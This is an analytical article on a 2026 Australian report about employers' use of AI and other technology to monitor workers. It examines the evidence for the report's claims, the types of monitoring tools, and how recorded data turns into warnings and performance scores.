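# The October 2026 report on hidden AI monitoring of Australian workers

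## What the report is and what it says

*Drawing the Line* is a report on how Australian employers use cameras, software and other technology to monitor their workers. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) published it on 20 October 2026. The institute argues that such monitoring has spread to all kinds of workplaces, that some of it harms people, and that most workers do not know its full extent. It wants the federal government to set a legal standard for all monitoring of workers. The report was also covered abroad. For example, The News International, a Pakistani daily, relayed a story from The Guardian under the headline *Australian employers using AI to track workers without their knowledge, report warns* (2026).

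The institute accepts that employers have always checked whether people turn up and do their jobs, but it is concerned about how much further the newer tools reach. According to *AI ‘supercharging’ surveillance of Australian workers* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, the institute describes tools including keystroke tracking, screen capture, the monitoring of email and messages, AI-enabled webcams, fingerprint scans and wearable neurotechnology, which picks up signals from the brain or nerves.

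### The March snapshot and the October report

*Drawing the Line* is part of a project that the institute introduced seven months earlier. *Surveillance Creep* (Farthing, Sacher and colleagues, 2026) gave a first account of the monitoring tools on the Australian market, the harms that workers and unions attribute to them, and the gaps in the law. The institute called it a snapshot report and said the project aimed to produce a law reform proposal to protect workers' human rights. Edward Santow, one of the four authors, is the institute's co-director and a former Australian Human Rights Commissioner. In October, he told a parliamentary committee on the institute's behalf that AI was "supercharging" the surveillance of workers.

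The snapshot reviews academic research, union submissions to a parliamentary inquiry in the state of Victoria, press investigations and product descriptions. It also uses one new poll, which the philanthropic Minderoo Foundation commissioned from the polling firm Talbot Mills. It reports no workplace inspections or software audits of its own. It acknowledges that the subject is understudied in Australia, and that the available figures come from different groups of people, in samples of different sizes, and are in some cases several years old.

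The October report uses some of the same evidence. EconoTimes' *Australian Institute Urges Legal Fairness Test for Workplace Surveillance* (2026) attributes its figures on awareness to the Minderoo poll. Information Age adds testimony from two union bodies, the Australian Workers' Union and the Victorian Trades Hall Council. The council described a young worker whose employer required her to stay on a Zoom video call all working day, and who left without another job to go to. Such testimony is good evidence that a practice exists and of what it is like to work under it, but much weaker evidence of how common the practice is, since people seldom contact a union when nothing has gone wrong.

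The institute held a consultation between the snapshot and the October report. Farthing and colleagues had presented their reform idea as a preliminary view, to be tested with industry, unions, civil society, government representatives and independent experts. The federal government had already promised to add a "fair and reasonable" requirement to privacy law. The institute asked these groups whether the requirement's criteria were a suitable basis for judging if surveillance of workers is legitimate, and whether the law should spell out those criteria for the workplace in particular. UTS announced the consultation when it released the snapshot, and the October report contains the fuller set of recommendations.

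The October report and the March snapshot are easy to confuse because they share a publisher, a subject and a poll. The report's title also echoes a heading in the snapshot, "Where should we draw the line?" But two of the October recommendations, a complaints channel at the national workplace tribunal and a ministerial power to ban products, do not appear in the snapshot.

### What counts as surveillance, and who counts as a worker

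The snapshot defines worker surveillance as using technology to observe workers in order to manage or influence them or to make decisions about them. The data may concern a person's location, messages, body, facial expression or computer use, but the definition covers only observation for these purposes. For example, a shop camera aimed at thieves is covered once a manager uses the footage to judge the staff.

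Surveillance in this sense can be reasonable or unreasonable, and the institute usually calls the reasonable kind "monitoring". Farthing and colleagues' examples of reasonable monitoring include identity checks that protect confidential files and systems that track miners' locations for safety. They also consider productivity a legitimate aim, but say that employers can pursue a legitimate aim in an unreasonable way. For example, they consider it unnecessary to record an employee's voice all day to find out whether she has finished her tasks when a supervisor could look at the finished tasks.

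"Worker" is a broader term than "employee" because it includes independent contractors and gig workers, who take on jobs piece by piece, often through a platform such as Uber, and have no ordinary contract of employment. The distinction matters legally because some Australian laws protect only employees. The broader term also reflects the fact that some of the monitoring is of remote workers. Farthing and colleagues note that a high proportion of remote workers are contractors or gig workers, with fewer protections than employees and less power to negotiate.

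Covert monitoring is monitoring that the employer conceals or does not disclose. Workers can also be unaware of monitoring that their employer did disclose, perhaps in a policy they skimmed or forgot. The institute's term, the "awareness gap", covers both cases because it refers to the difference between how much monitoring takes place and how much of it workers know about.

### Three causes

Farthing and colleagues name three developments behind the growth of monitoring. The first is price, because human supervision takes time and money, whereas the new tools are relatively cheap and any employer can buy them. The second is that more people have worked from home or on flexible arrangements since the COVID-19 pandemic, out of their managers' sight, and employers have looked for ways to monitor them there. The third is AI itself, which lets employers collect and analyse far more data than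 a person could read, and extends observation to workers' homes, bodies and emotions.

EconoTimes reports that the October document links the spread of surveillance to cheaper technology and remote work as well as AI. Santow's evidence to Parliament emphasised AI, as did most headlines, but the published evidence for it is thinner than for the other two causes. Cheap software and remote work would have increased monitoring without any AI. The surveys of Australian employers that Farthing and colleagues cite date from 2020 and 2021, so they cover the pandemic but predate the spread of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Farthing and colleagues support their account of later growth with a market-research estimate, which put worldwide sales of monitoring software at US$1.98 billion in 2024 and forecast US$6.11 billion by 2033. Neither number is specific to Australia. It is plausible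 that AI in particular has increased monitoring in Australian workplaces, but the evidence is mainly what the new products can do and what workers and their unions report.

### The institutions behind the recommendations

In Australia, both federal and state governments make laws affecting workplace monitoring. The federal Fair Work Act 2009 governs most private-sector employment. Under the Act, the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, decides unfair dismissal claims and approves enterprise agreements, which set conditions negotiated between employers and workers at one or more businesses. Modern awards set minimum conditions for a whole industry or occupation. Awards and agreements are legally binding, so the employers they cover would have to follow any rule in them about cameras or tracking.

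Privacy has a separate federal law, the Privacy Act 1988, and a separate regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner. EconoTimes cites the regulator's guidance that the Act does not specifically address workplace surveillance. The Act's employee records exemption also excludes private employers' acts that are directly related to both the employment relationship and an employee record they hold.

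The states and territories add their own surveillance laws. New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory have workplace surveillance statutes. Victoria has none, as the law firm HFW notes, although its general surveillance law still applies at work. A company with offices in Sydney and Melbourne therefore works under two sets of rules, and its employees may have different protections even if they do the same job on the same software. Farthing and colleagues treat this as a problem for employers as well as staff, suggesting that the uncertainty may deter careful businesses from legitimate monitoring while less scrupulous ones get away with practices they could not justify.

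In October the institute recommended that Parliament amend the Fair Work Act to require that any monitoring of workers be "fair and reasonable". It also recommended a dedicated channel for workers to take privacy complaints to the Fair Work Commission. Enterprise agreements and modern awards would set more detailed rules for particular workplaces, and regulators would publish guidance. After public consultation and advice from regulators, a minister could prohibit products that pose an unacceptable risk to workers' rights. The News International reports that employers would also have to justify surveillance and consult employees about it. The institute also wants the federal government to simplify existing laws and lead the states towards consistent laws.

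An earlier parliamentary committee recommended a similar role for the Fair Work Commission, according to the trade publication HR Leader. The institute's own position has changed since March, when it proposed building on the requirement that the government had promised for the Privacy Act, with matching amendments to a small number of other laws. By October it wanted the standard in the Fair Work Act. This would put the standard beyond the employee records exemption, which applies only to the Privacy Act, and give disputes to a tribunal that already hears cases between workers and employers.

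### "Without their knowledge"

The News International's headline claims that employers use AI to track workers and that they do so without the workers' knowledge. The article itself makes a more modest claim about AI. The tools it lists are CCTV cameras, keystroke monitoring, office access cards and workplace messaging platforms, all of which employers had before the current generation of AI and can run without it. Farthing and colleagues make this distinction, counting closed-circuit cameras and audio recorders as monitoring technology separate from AI-powered products.

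The second claim is stronger than the institute's wording. In the passage that Information Age quotes from *Drawing the Line*, the institute writes that most workers "simply don't know the true extent of surveillance they are subjected to". A worker who knows that her employer reads her email, but not that it also logs her keystrokes, would fit the institute's sentence but not the headline. The institute then says that the awareness gap "is quickly closing", which is hard to reconcile with a story of workers knowing less and less about how they are monitored. The claim that the gap is closing is also hard to verify from the Minderoo poll, because a single survey cannot show a trend.

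The closest match to the headline is a sentence about remote workers in the March snapshot, where Farthing and colleagues write that employers can turn work-issued and personal devices into surveillance devices, "often without workers' knowledge or genuine consent". This wording also covers workers who know about the monitoring but could not refuse it. Blackham, Goldenfein and Tham (2025) used similar words before either document appeared, in *Being monitored at work?*, an article for The Conversation about an earlier report. They wrote that Australian employers monitor employees "frequently without workers' knowledge or consent".

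The finding that best supports the headline, that only 9 percent of respondents knew of monitoring in their own workplace, was also not new in October. It was already in the snapshot, but the university's March announcement left it out and led with workers' worries about intrusive tools. The press coverage that followed focused on the law instead. Information Age's *Laws not keeping pace with workplace surveillance* quoted Sarah Sacher, who co-wrote the snapshot, as saying that employment contracts are "often vague about what forms of monitoring are used". She was criticising poor disclosure, which is different from secrecy.

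The News International's article gives three examples of workplace monitoring. A fast-food chain allegedly used cameras in changing rooms to stop staff using their phones, a supermarket cashier received a final written warning after an AI system counted her scanning errors, and a Microsoft Teams feature can update an employee's office location when they join the workplace Wi-Fi. All three raise questions of fairness or privacy, but they do not settle whether the monitoring was secret, because the article does not report that the employer concealed it in any of them.

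The poll measured what respondents knew, not what their employers had told them, so it remains open whether Australian employers mostly hide their monitoring or mostly disclose it in ways that workers fail to notice. Farthing and colleagues describe both. They cite press reports that Safetrac, a Victorian compliance training company, recorded staff through their laptops at home without telling them. They also describe employers who put a general statement about surveillance into a contract or policy and may treat a lack of objection as consent. They warn that AI tools can be added to computer systems that a workplace already uses, in which case workers may see no sign that anything has changed.

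One remedy is a duty to notify workers, which would make it unlawful to hide monitoring. A duty to consult them would go further. Neither would do much for a worker whose contract mentions monitoring too vaguely to inform her, or one who understands the terms but needs the job. For these workers, the institute proposes a standard that would bind employers whether or not the worker had agreed to the monitoring.

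## What the monitoring tools record

Whether monitoring is reasonable depends partly on what it records, and the tools differ a good deal. Farthing and colleagues sort those on the Australian market into six groups by what they observe: device and online activity; location, movement and breaks; speech; images; biometrics, meaning bodily features that can identify a person; and emotion, attention and physical state. *Inquiry into workplace surveillance*, a Victorian parliamentary committee's May 2025 report, uses five broader categories. One includes bag checks, mystery shoppers and private investigators, which require no special technology.

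Nearly every group includes older tools that work without AI and functions that depend on it, and a single product may offer both.

| What the tools observe | Works without AI | Depends on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Device and online activity | Keystroke logs, screenshots, web filters, records of time online | Judging the tone of messages, spotting changes in a worker's habits |
| Location, movement and breaks | Access cards, GPS trackers, radio tags, desk sensors | Some systems that score trips or predict behaviour |
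| Speech | Call recorders, laptop and wearable microphones | Automatic transcription, labelling of tone |
| Images | Closed-circuit, body-worn and web cameras | Recognising people or objects, searching footage |
| Biometrics | Basic fingerprint readers | Modern face recognition |
| Emotion, attention and physical state | Heart-rate sensors | Inferring mood or concentration |

Farthing and colleagues distinguish AI tools from other software slightly differently. They give email tracking as an example of an AI-powered product, but software can log senders, times and keywords without AI. It needs AI to judge what a message means or what mood its author was in.

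### Device and online activity

A keystroke logger records the keys a worker presses, and a screen-capture tool records the display. According to the Parliament of Victoria, monitoring tools can log keystrokes continuously and may take screenshots and webcam photos at random moments. Other programs log which websites and applications a worker opens, and for how long. The Australian Services Union (2024) told the committee that employers observe screens in real time, track click and keystroke rates and access emails. A keystroke rate shows only that someone was typing, whereas a full log contains the text, including anything private.

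Some employers may not need extra software to monitor their workers. Privacy International's *WFH*, a 2022 investigation with students from University College London, found features in Microsoft's Office 365 that could let employers see all communications and activity on Microsoft services without employees' knowledge. Because of its age, the investigation is not a reliable guide to the product's current settings.

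### Teramind on a work laptop

Teramind, monitoring software from a US company of the same name, combines many of these functions. The British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch investigated it in *Bossware* (2024), and Farthing and colleagues rely on that account.

The employer installs the software on the worker's computer, as Safetrac did with the laptops of staff working from home. The software can track almost everything that happens on the machine, down to single clicks and keystrokes. It can also monitor the clipboard, which holds whatever the worker copies, and find and classify content.

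Supervisors see the results on a dashboard, with detailed and immediate updates on individual staff, and can open a live view of a worker's screen. The software also sends them a "behaviour alert" for certain activity, which can include a visit to a job-listing website or an email that the software assesses as angry.

Only some of this monitoring requires AI. Logging keystrokes and relaying a screen are old techniques, and software can detect a visit to a jobs site by checking the address against a list. Identifying an angry email requires software that classifies language, but a supervisor without that function would still have a nearly complete record of what the worker did on the computer.

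Big Brother Watch lists detecting insider threats, managing compliance and managing risk among Teramind's uses. The Victorian committee accepted that careless or rogue employees can cause data breaches, and EconoTimes reports that the institute counts cybersecurity among employers' reasons for monitoring. But managers can also use software installed for security to find out who is looking for another job. Teramind keeps its client list secret, so it is hard to say how many employers use it.

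### Location, movement and breaks

Some monitoring tools need no AI. An office access card system records a card number, a door and a time. A Microsoft Teams feature infers a worker's location from the office Wi-Fi, and some workers use an app to sign in after lunch. At a hearing, the Victorian Trades Hall Council read out one worker's complaint that such an app registered when someone was one minute late back from lunch but failed to work "half the time" (Parliament of Victoria, 2024).

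These tools record a moment, whereas GPS trackers in phones and vehicles can report a worker's position throughout a shift. Wearable devices may add motion sensors and microphones, and the Victorian committee noted that these devices can follow a worker all day because they are always on. Other systems count tasks. Australian laundry operators told the committee that their software tracks how fast each line worker feeds items into equipment such as folding machines. Some workplaces compare such rates with targets or with colleagues' rates and show the results on screens everyone can see.

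Farthing and colleagues approve of tracking that keeps miners safe. They also approve of a hypothetical delivery company that tracks its vans to plan routes, follow deliveries and improve emergency responses. The company explains the tracking in a policy and on a notice on the dashboard, and drivers who also use the van privately can switch the tracker off after hours.

Employers can also use GPS tracking to score workers. *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons* (Wilkins, 2026) describes Drivosity, an app that many Domino's delivery drivers in the United States must install on their own phones and keep open for the whole shift. The app tracks drivers by GPS, and its AI scores each trip from 1 to 100. Some American systems also collect data outside working hours, according to a Californian report summarised in *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled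 At Work?* (Lansing, 2026).

People other than managers might see location data. In evidence in the Parliament of Australia's *Data, privacy and surveillance*, Robert Potter, national secretary of the Australian Services Union, warned that workers and their families could be at risk if perpetrators of domestic violence gained access to the tracking of people who work from home. That risk would exist even if the employer had collected the data for a good reason.

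### Speech

Employers can record speech through telephone systems, laptop microphones, wearable devices and voice assistants. Without AI, somebody has to listen to the recordings, which limits how much a manager can check. AI removes most of that limit, because software can transcribe every call, search the text and label the wording or tone. Wilkins reports that Burger King in the United States uses a language model named Patty to check that drive-through staff say "please" and "thank you".

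This group also includes Australian evidence of AI. A Finance Sector Union representative told the Victorian inquiry about an AI recording tool that labelled a member's conversation as negative. The Building Industry Group (2024), an alliance of construction unions, reported phones "tapped" to record conversations. This allegation is serious, but it comes from one side of an industrial relationship and concerns recording, which doesn't require AI.

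Farthing and colleagues don't object when a customer service company records its hotline calls for training and tells both staff and callers. They do object when an AI system rates the same calls for "negative sentiment" and the ratings count against staff, though the recording itself may be identical.

### Images

Closed-circuit cameras usually record for as long as they are switched on. Body-worn cameras move with the worker, and webcams may take only occasional photos. Before modern AI, a person watched the live feed or reviewed the footage. AI lets software recognise people and objects, follow their movements and search many hours of video. Yum Brands, which owns KFC and Taco Bell, has deployed such a system in the United States to track spillage and efficiency in its kitchens.

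Much of what Australian unions have reported involves cameras, with no mention of such analysis. The Building Industry Group says that in one construction dispute, the Electrical Trades Union issued a safety notice asking a company to cover its site cameras and threatened to stop work if it didn't do so within 24 hours. The company complied. At a hearing in September 2024, a union witness said that cameras on the outside of work vehicles kept running for up to three hours after the driver turned the vehicle off. The concern was that workers in remote places sometimes have to relieve themselves at the roadside (Parliament of Victoria, 2024). The three-hour figure is second-hand, because the witness was passing on what others had told the union.

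The Victorian committee noted that employers have also used closed-circuit and body-worn cameras to reduce harm to health, transport and retail staff who deal with violent or aggressive members of the public.

*Drawing the Line* includes an allegation that a fast-food chain put cameras where staff change, to keep them off their phones, according to The News International. This is the most troubling camera example in the October coverage, and also one of the least documented. The newspaper's account, taken from The Guardian, doesn't identify the chain or the person who made the allegation, or give a date or place. It also doesn't report whether the cameras recorded anything, whether the staff knew about them or whether any authority investigated. The allegation is unproven, and nothing in the published description indicates that the cameras used AI. An ordinary camera would be enough for the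 purpose, and Victoria's ban on cameras in workplace change rooms applies to ordinary cameras too.

### Biometrics

A biometric system scans a worker's finger, face or eye at enrolment and compares later scans with the stored record. Basic fingerprint readers did this long before today's AI, but modern face recognition relies on machine learning. The Victorian committee used a wider definition that includes voice and gait recognition, cheek swabs and blood samples.

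The best-documented cases are British. Serco, an outsourcing company, and associated leisure trusts made about 7 million face and fingerprint scans to check the attendance of about 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centres. Serco argued that only biometrics could prevent workers from clocking in for one another, but in February 2024 the UK's Information Commissioner found that cards, fobs or sign-in sheets would serve the same purpose and ordered Serco and the trusts to stop. Delivery platforms check more often. Big Brother Watch reports that Uber Eats and Deliveroo randomly ask couriers to verify their identity again while they work.

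Farthing and colleagues accept identity checks that protect confidential files, but they reject face recognition at the staff entrance of an imagined clothing store, where a swipe card would be enough. Like the Information Commissioner, they ask whether a less intrusive method would work. After a data breach, a worker can't change her face or fingerprint the way she could replace a lost card.

### Emotion, attention and physical state

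Emotion recognition depends almost entirely on AI, whereas in the other groups AI mostly speeds up the reading of records that a person could in principle read. The software infers what a worker feels from facial expressions, tone of voice or the wording of emails, though not necessarily reliably. In 2021 Fujitsu announced a model that, according to the company, measures concentration from facial expressions.

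Physical sensors in smartwatches, headsets and chest straps can measure heart rate and other signs of stress or fatigue, and a heart-rate reading doesn't involve guessing a worker's mood. Some sensors are clearly useful for safety. The Victorian committee mentions monitors in vehicles and heavy machinery that raise an alert when a driver is tired.

Farthing and colleagues also include wearable neurotechnology among the tools on the Australian market.

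### Combining the records

Door logs, call recordings and browsing histories have often been kept in separate systems, so managers had to combine them by hand. AI makes this much easier. *Slippery Slope*, a paper from the University of Melbourne, describes systems that use many sources of workplace data to predict employees' behaviour and preferences. According to the Victorian committee, such software can learn a worker's normal pattern, notify a manager when it changes, and predict that the worker will ask for a raise or look for another job. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a US group that helps workers organise, calls the resulting data sets "dossiers" (Bussewitz, 2026, *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*).

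The most important thing AI adds is probably the ability to combine records that look harmless one at a time. A single late arrival in a door log means little, but if the same worker also sends fewer emails and visits a jobs site, software may predict that they will resign.

The data may also leave the workplace. Farthing and colleagues note that employers and technology companies use some of it to train AI models. It is often hard to find out where the data goes in a particular case, and the Victorian committee found little transparency about how employers in the state use, share and store what they collect.

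### In use in Australia, or only on sale

*Drawing the Line*, as quoted in Information Age, says, "These tools are being rolled out across the full range of Australian workplaces." The evidence for this is good for some groups and weak for others.

The evidence is strongest for computer monitoring, cameras and location tracking. In a 2024 survey by the National Tertiary Education Union, 53 percent of 455 respondents in Victoria reported surveillance at work. The most common forms were visual recording and the monitoring of computer use, emails and work metrics, all of which can run without AI. In a 2021 survey by a law firm now known as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 91 percent of Australian employers said they used software to monitor the location of their remote workers. Neither survey is a random sample of all workplaces, but together with the union evidence they leave little doubt that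 these tools are commonly used.

The Australian evidence on biometrics is more general. The Australian Services Union told the Victorian inquiry that employers gather biometric data, but the cases with names and numbers come from Britain. The evidence on AI speech analysis includes at least the Finance Sector Union's example. Farthing and colleagues write that employers already use emotion recognition to make decisions, and that recruitment is a frequently cited example. Yet UTS called the technology "experimental" when it announced the March snapshot in *Australian law must protect workers from harmful tech enabled surveillance* (2026).

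Of the tools listed, wearable neurotechnology has the least evidence of use in Australia. The institute listed it in both March and October, but neither the snapshot nor Information Age's account of the October report names an Australian employer that uses it. Until one is identified, it belongs among the products Australian employers could buy rather than those they are known to use.

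## How recorded data becomes a rating, a warning or a pay decision

A log of keystrokes or a count of scanned groceries affects a worker only when someone uses it to judge her. Farthing and colleagues write that such data can inform decisions about hours, pay, leave, task allocation, hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. Algorithmic management is the use of software, in place of a human supervisor, to assign, time or rate work or to discipline workers. *For All of Us* (Dyrenfurth, Whitworth and Meagher, 2026) examines its use in retail and warehousing. Gerard Dwyer, national secretary of the shop workers' union, writes in the foreword that it is also reshaping fast food and logistics.

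The Nightly's *Almost half of all Aussie workplaces admit to using AI to spy* cites a law firm's survey in which 64 percent of Australian employers used automated tools to assess performance and 52 percent used them to monitor remote staff. An automated tool can be as simple as a dashboard, so the 64 percent figure doesn't show how many employers let software make the decisions.

### From record to decision

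The process has five steps. In an imaginary call centre, the telephone system records when each call starts and ends. Software calculates each agent's average call length, then compares it with a target of, say, six minutes. An agent who averages seven minutes gets a low score, or her supervisor gets an alert. The supervisor or the software then decides whether to warn her. Mistakes can occur at every step, and a manager who sees only the final score is unlikely to notice them.

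The record may be wrong, as with the sign-in app that one Victorian worker said failed half the time. It may also be accurate but used for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. Farthing and colleagues call this "purpose creep" and give the example of an employer that installs cameras to protect staff from abusive customers, then uses them to monitor the staff. A camera placed to film customers may miss most of what the worker was doing.

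A metric may measure the wrong thing. Farthing and colleagues write that counting output makes sense in fruit picking but much less in customer service, where a quick answer may be a bad one. They also object to counting emails, meetings or time active on a device, because none of these shows how good a worker's judgment is. The Finance Sector Union told a federal committee that keystroke counts are a poor proxy for productivity and that the data employers feed into AI leaves out the worker's circumstances (Parliament of Australia). An employer that measures time away from the task can also count toilet breaks as lost output. The Australian Workers' Union has described warehouse staff whose toilet breaks were monitored, according to Information Age.

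Even when a metric is sound, the target it is compared with can be unreasonable. SDA's *Shop and warehouse workers welcome new digital safety laws*, a statement from the New South Wales branch of Dwyer's union, quotes a supermarket manager who said the roster fell from roughly 342 hours to 329 after a review, and that the time allowed for filling shelves shrank by half an hour. The manager had no rates to check the new total against, and said staff had been asked "just to trust the curve". Another worker complained that the staffing software doesn't adjust when someone calls in sick, so the target still counts the absent worker.

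Alerts and scores summarise all this so that a supervisor can read it quickly. Farthing and colleagues note that some systems also send warnings or nudges directly to workers. The timing of an alert matters a great deal. A distribution centre worker quoted by the SDA said that slowing down "even for a moment" brought a warning. An online order picker said there was no way to tell the task-setting software that someone was struggling. The union chose these anonymous quotations to support a bill, but they do show a design fault, which is that a score can't reflect circumstances the system never records.

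Employers have a respectable reason to involve software in the final decision, because managers have favourites. In Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, the SDA, a union, discusses automated rostering that may be intended to avoid preferential treatment, but the union found that the system was harder on carers, casuals and part-timers. A rule that treats everyone's availability alike will tend to disadvantage people with limited availability.

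Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, shows how software and people can share a decision to dismiss a worker. Andon Labs runs the shop as an experiment with an AI manager called Luna, which uses Anthropic's Claude models. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had failed to recall the lateness policy it wrote itself. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, and that humans reviewed and carried out the decision. Although the evidence against the worker was strong, a manager that loses track of its own rule can't be relied on to apply it evenly.

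### The Woolworths "Framework"

The best-known Australian case involves all five steps. The supermarket chain Woolworths monitored its warehouse workers under a program called "the Framework". According to Farthing and colleagues, workers wore headsets that gave them AI-generated instructions on which items to pick. The program gave each worker a "pick rate", a standard for how fast they should pick and move items, based on an algorithm's estimate of how long each task should take. Workers received a performance score at the end of each day and could be disciplined if they scored below 100 percent.

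Employers have timed manual work with stopwatches for more than a century. Software now lets them calculate an expected time for every order and compare it with every worker's actual time, every day. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what the estimate allows for. Critics of the Framework said it ignored incidents beyond workers' control and differences between workers.

The second complaint matters because delays outside a worker's control can lower her score. Suppose the software allows 420 minutes for a day's orders and divides that by the time she actually takes, though Woolworths' own formula may differ. If she takes 420 minutes, she scores 100 percent. If a spill closes an aisle and delays her by 21 minutes, she takes 441 minutes and scores about 95 percent, although she worked just as fast. Her score stays at that level unless someone records the spill and corrects the allowance.

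The meaning of a score also depends on what 100 percent represents. If it represents the time an average worker takes, about half of all results will fall below it, however hard everyone works. If it represents a pace that nearly everyone can keep up safely, a low score means much more. The published description of the Framework doesn't make clear which it was.

In November 2024 more than 1,500 workers went on strike, and Farthing and colleagues name dissatisfaction with the Framework as one factor. They put the cost at an estimated $140 million "hit to profits". But the headline they cite, from the Australian Financial Review of 9 December 2024, refers to a hit to sales and adds that the company expected the figure to rise. A supermarket keeps only a small part of each dollar of sales as profit, so the difference is large, and the $140 million is best read as an early estimate of lost sales.

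Farthing and colleagues don't give Woolworths' side of the dispute. The program has a clear commercial reason, since slow warehouses leave shops short of stock, and a calculated standard could be fairer than a supervisor's impression if its allowances were good. Farthing and colleagues write about the Framework in the past tense, but they don't explain how the strike ended or whether Woolworths has since dropped the 100 percent standard. Their account is good evidence of what workers objected to in 2024, but not of conditions in Woolworths' warehouses today.

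Complaints about such systems extend beyond one company. A few months before the strike, the United Workers Union told the Victorian inquiry in *Surveillance in Australian Workplaces* (2024) that members in a range of industries found surveillance "overtly punitive" and opaque. For Monash University's *Workers in Transition* (2025), researchers interviewed 30 retail and warehouse workers, 16 of them affiliated with the SDA, about topics including headsets, scanners and automated task-setting.

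### A warning over one item in 533

The supermarket cashier's dispute is about errors rather than speed. According to The News International, the cashier received a final written warning, usually the last formal step before dismissal, after an AI system detected an error rate of 0.18 percent, which the newspaper describes as roughly one mistake in every 533 items. (One in 533 is closer to 0.19 percent.) The newspaper doesn't name the supermarket or report how many items the system checked, what limit the employer had set, or whether a person reviewed the errors before the warning went out.

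The number of items matters because small counts vary a lot by chance. Suppose a cashier scans 5,000 items in a shift and has a constant 0.18 percent chance of making a mistake on each one. She will average 9 errors a shift. If the errors are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and will fall between 3 and 16 in about 98 percent of shifts. Her measured error rate in those shifts will range from 0.06 to 0.32 percent, even though she is equally careful every day.

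If the software sent an alert whenever a shift had more than 12 errors, this cashier would trigger one in about one shift in eight. Over a five-shift week, she would have a nearly even chance of at least one alert without any change in her work. A manager who saw only the alert might conclude that she had become careless.

A longer record solves much of this problem. Over 20 such shifts she would scan 100,000 items and make about 180 errors, and her measured rate would usually fall between 0.15 and 0.21 percent if only chance affected it. Real error rates would probably vary more, because errors come in clusters. For example, one product with a faulty barcode can cause a run of mistakes in an afternoon.

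Even a precise rate doesn't show whether the cashier is worse than her colleagues. If they averaged one error in 5,000 items, her rate would be more than nine times theirs, and an employer could reasonably ask why. If they averaged one in 400, she would be better than average. The employer should also compare her with cashiers doing similar work, since those who serve many customers with loose fruit and vegetables have to enter more codes by hand. The warning would be unfair if the sample was short, the comparison was missing or the errors were not hers, but not simply because 0.18 percent is a small figure.

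The last possibility is real because the detector can make mistakes too. The New Daily (2023) reported that Woolworths uses overhead cameras and AI to look for items that a customer hasn't scanned properly. The screen then plays a short video of the product so that the customer can scan it again. The cameras are also angled to cover staffed checkouts. Researchers at the ADM+S Centre list such cameras among the measures supermarkets introduced against shoplifting, so using them to count a cashier's mistakes would be another case of purpose creep. Nothing published links the cashier to Woolworths or to this system.

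Inside Retail's *AI solution curbs self-checkout losses without alienating shoppers* gives Toshiba's own accuracy figure for its self-checkout system, 90 to 95 percent. That figure probably measures something narrower than accuracy across all items, such as how often the system is right about suspicious events. A wrong verdict on 5 percent of all items would mean 250 mistakes in a shift of 5,000 items, far more than the cashier's 9. Even a much better detector could mislead an employer. If it wrongly flagged only 0.18 percent of correctly scanned items, a cashier who made no mistakes would appear to make 9 a shift. To measure an error rate this low, an employer needs a detector with a far lower false alarm rate, or a person who checks the footage.

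### The minister's example

In July 2026 Amanda Rishworth, the federal Minister for Employment and Workplace Relations, told a similar story in a speech to the SDA, *Shop, Distributive and Allied Employees’ Association National Officials Meeting*. She described a shop worker with 20 years of excellent service whose employer brought in AI to track scanning at the checkout. The system found that the worker had scanned "a couple of items incorrectly" and immediately issued an automatic warning. Rishworth, a former SDA official, said a human manager could easily have recognised a human error.

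This may be the same worker as the cashier in the October report, but the published accounts don't establish it. Both accounts concern retail staff, scanning errors and AI, but Rishworth mentions an automatic notice and a couple of items, while The News International mentions a final written warning and an error rate. Neither identifies the worker, the employer or the date of the warning, and the newspaper doesn't mention 20 years of service.

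Rishworth's account, like the newspaper's, is second-hand, because she was repeating an example from the union. If it is accurate, it is the more troubling of the two, because the software detected the errors and issued the warning without human involvement. A couple of errors would also be far too few to estimate how careful the worker was.

### Sentiment analysis and a remark about rain

Sentiment analysis software labels speech or writing as positive, negative or neutral. Whether a label is right is less definite than whether an item was scanned correctly. Older classifiers count words from positive and negative lists, while newer ones use language models that take more account of context. An employer can average the labels over many of an agent's calls and treat the result as a measure of the agent.

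In the Finance Sector Union's example from the Victorian inquiry, the AI tool applied a negative label because of a single sentence, a union member's remark that "unfortunately it's been really rainy lately". The union's representative said the tool had adversely affected the member, but Farthing and colleagues, who retell the case, don't specify how.

The software may have been right that the remark was negative, since "unfortunately" is a negative word and the speaker was not pleased about the rain. But a negative remark about the weather isn't evidence of a bad attitude or poor service, and such small talk is often friendly. A more capable language model might well recognise the small talk, but the metric would still be bad, because someone who handles complaints or hardship claims will have more unhappy conversations than someone who opens new accounts, even if every label is correct.

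Farthing and colleagues suggest that employers survey customers to find out whether they are satisfied. Surveys measure customers' opinions directly and don't make agents worry about every word they say, although they have their own faults, including low response rates and customers who blame the agent for the company's policy.

### How reliable is emotion recognition?

Emotion recognition tools go beyond the tone of a person's words and try to infer the person's feelings. Farthing and colleagues conclude that these tools can't reliably identify emotions, which are complex and differ between individuals. The software may label a voice "warm" or "angry", a result that can look scientific but be impossible to verify. It may also give no clear reason for the label, so a worker has little to argue against.

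Part of the difficulty is that emotion systems usually learn from examples that other people have labelled, so they learn what observers think a happy or angry face looks like. Developers can check whether a face recognition system has identified the right employee, but testing an emotion system against similar labels can produce a high accuracy score without establishing what anyone felt. The people labelling the examples may mistake a frown of concentration for annoyance, and the software will then make the same mistake about workers.

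Errors may also affect some groups more than others. Farthing and colleagues write that inferences are often less reliable for ethnic minorities and people with disability, because of unrepresentative training data and design assumptions. They warn that a tool trained on neurotypical people may misclassify neurodiverse employees, whose expressions or eye contact may differ. *Slippery Slope* argues more broadly that AI increases the risk of error and bias when employers use data profiles to predict complex human behaviour.

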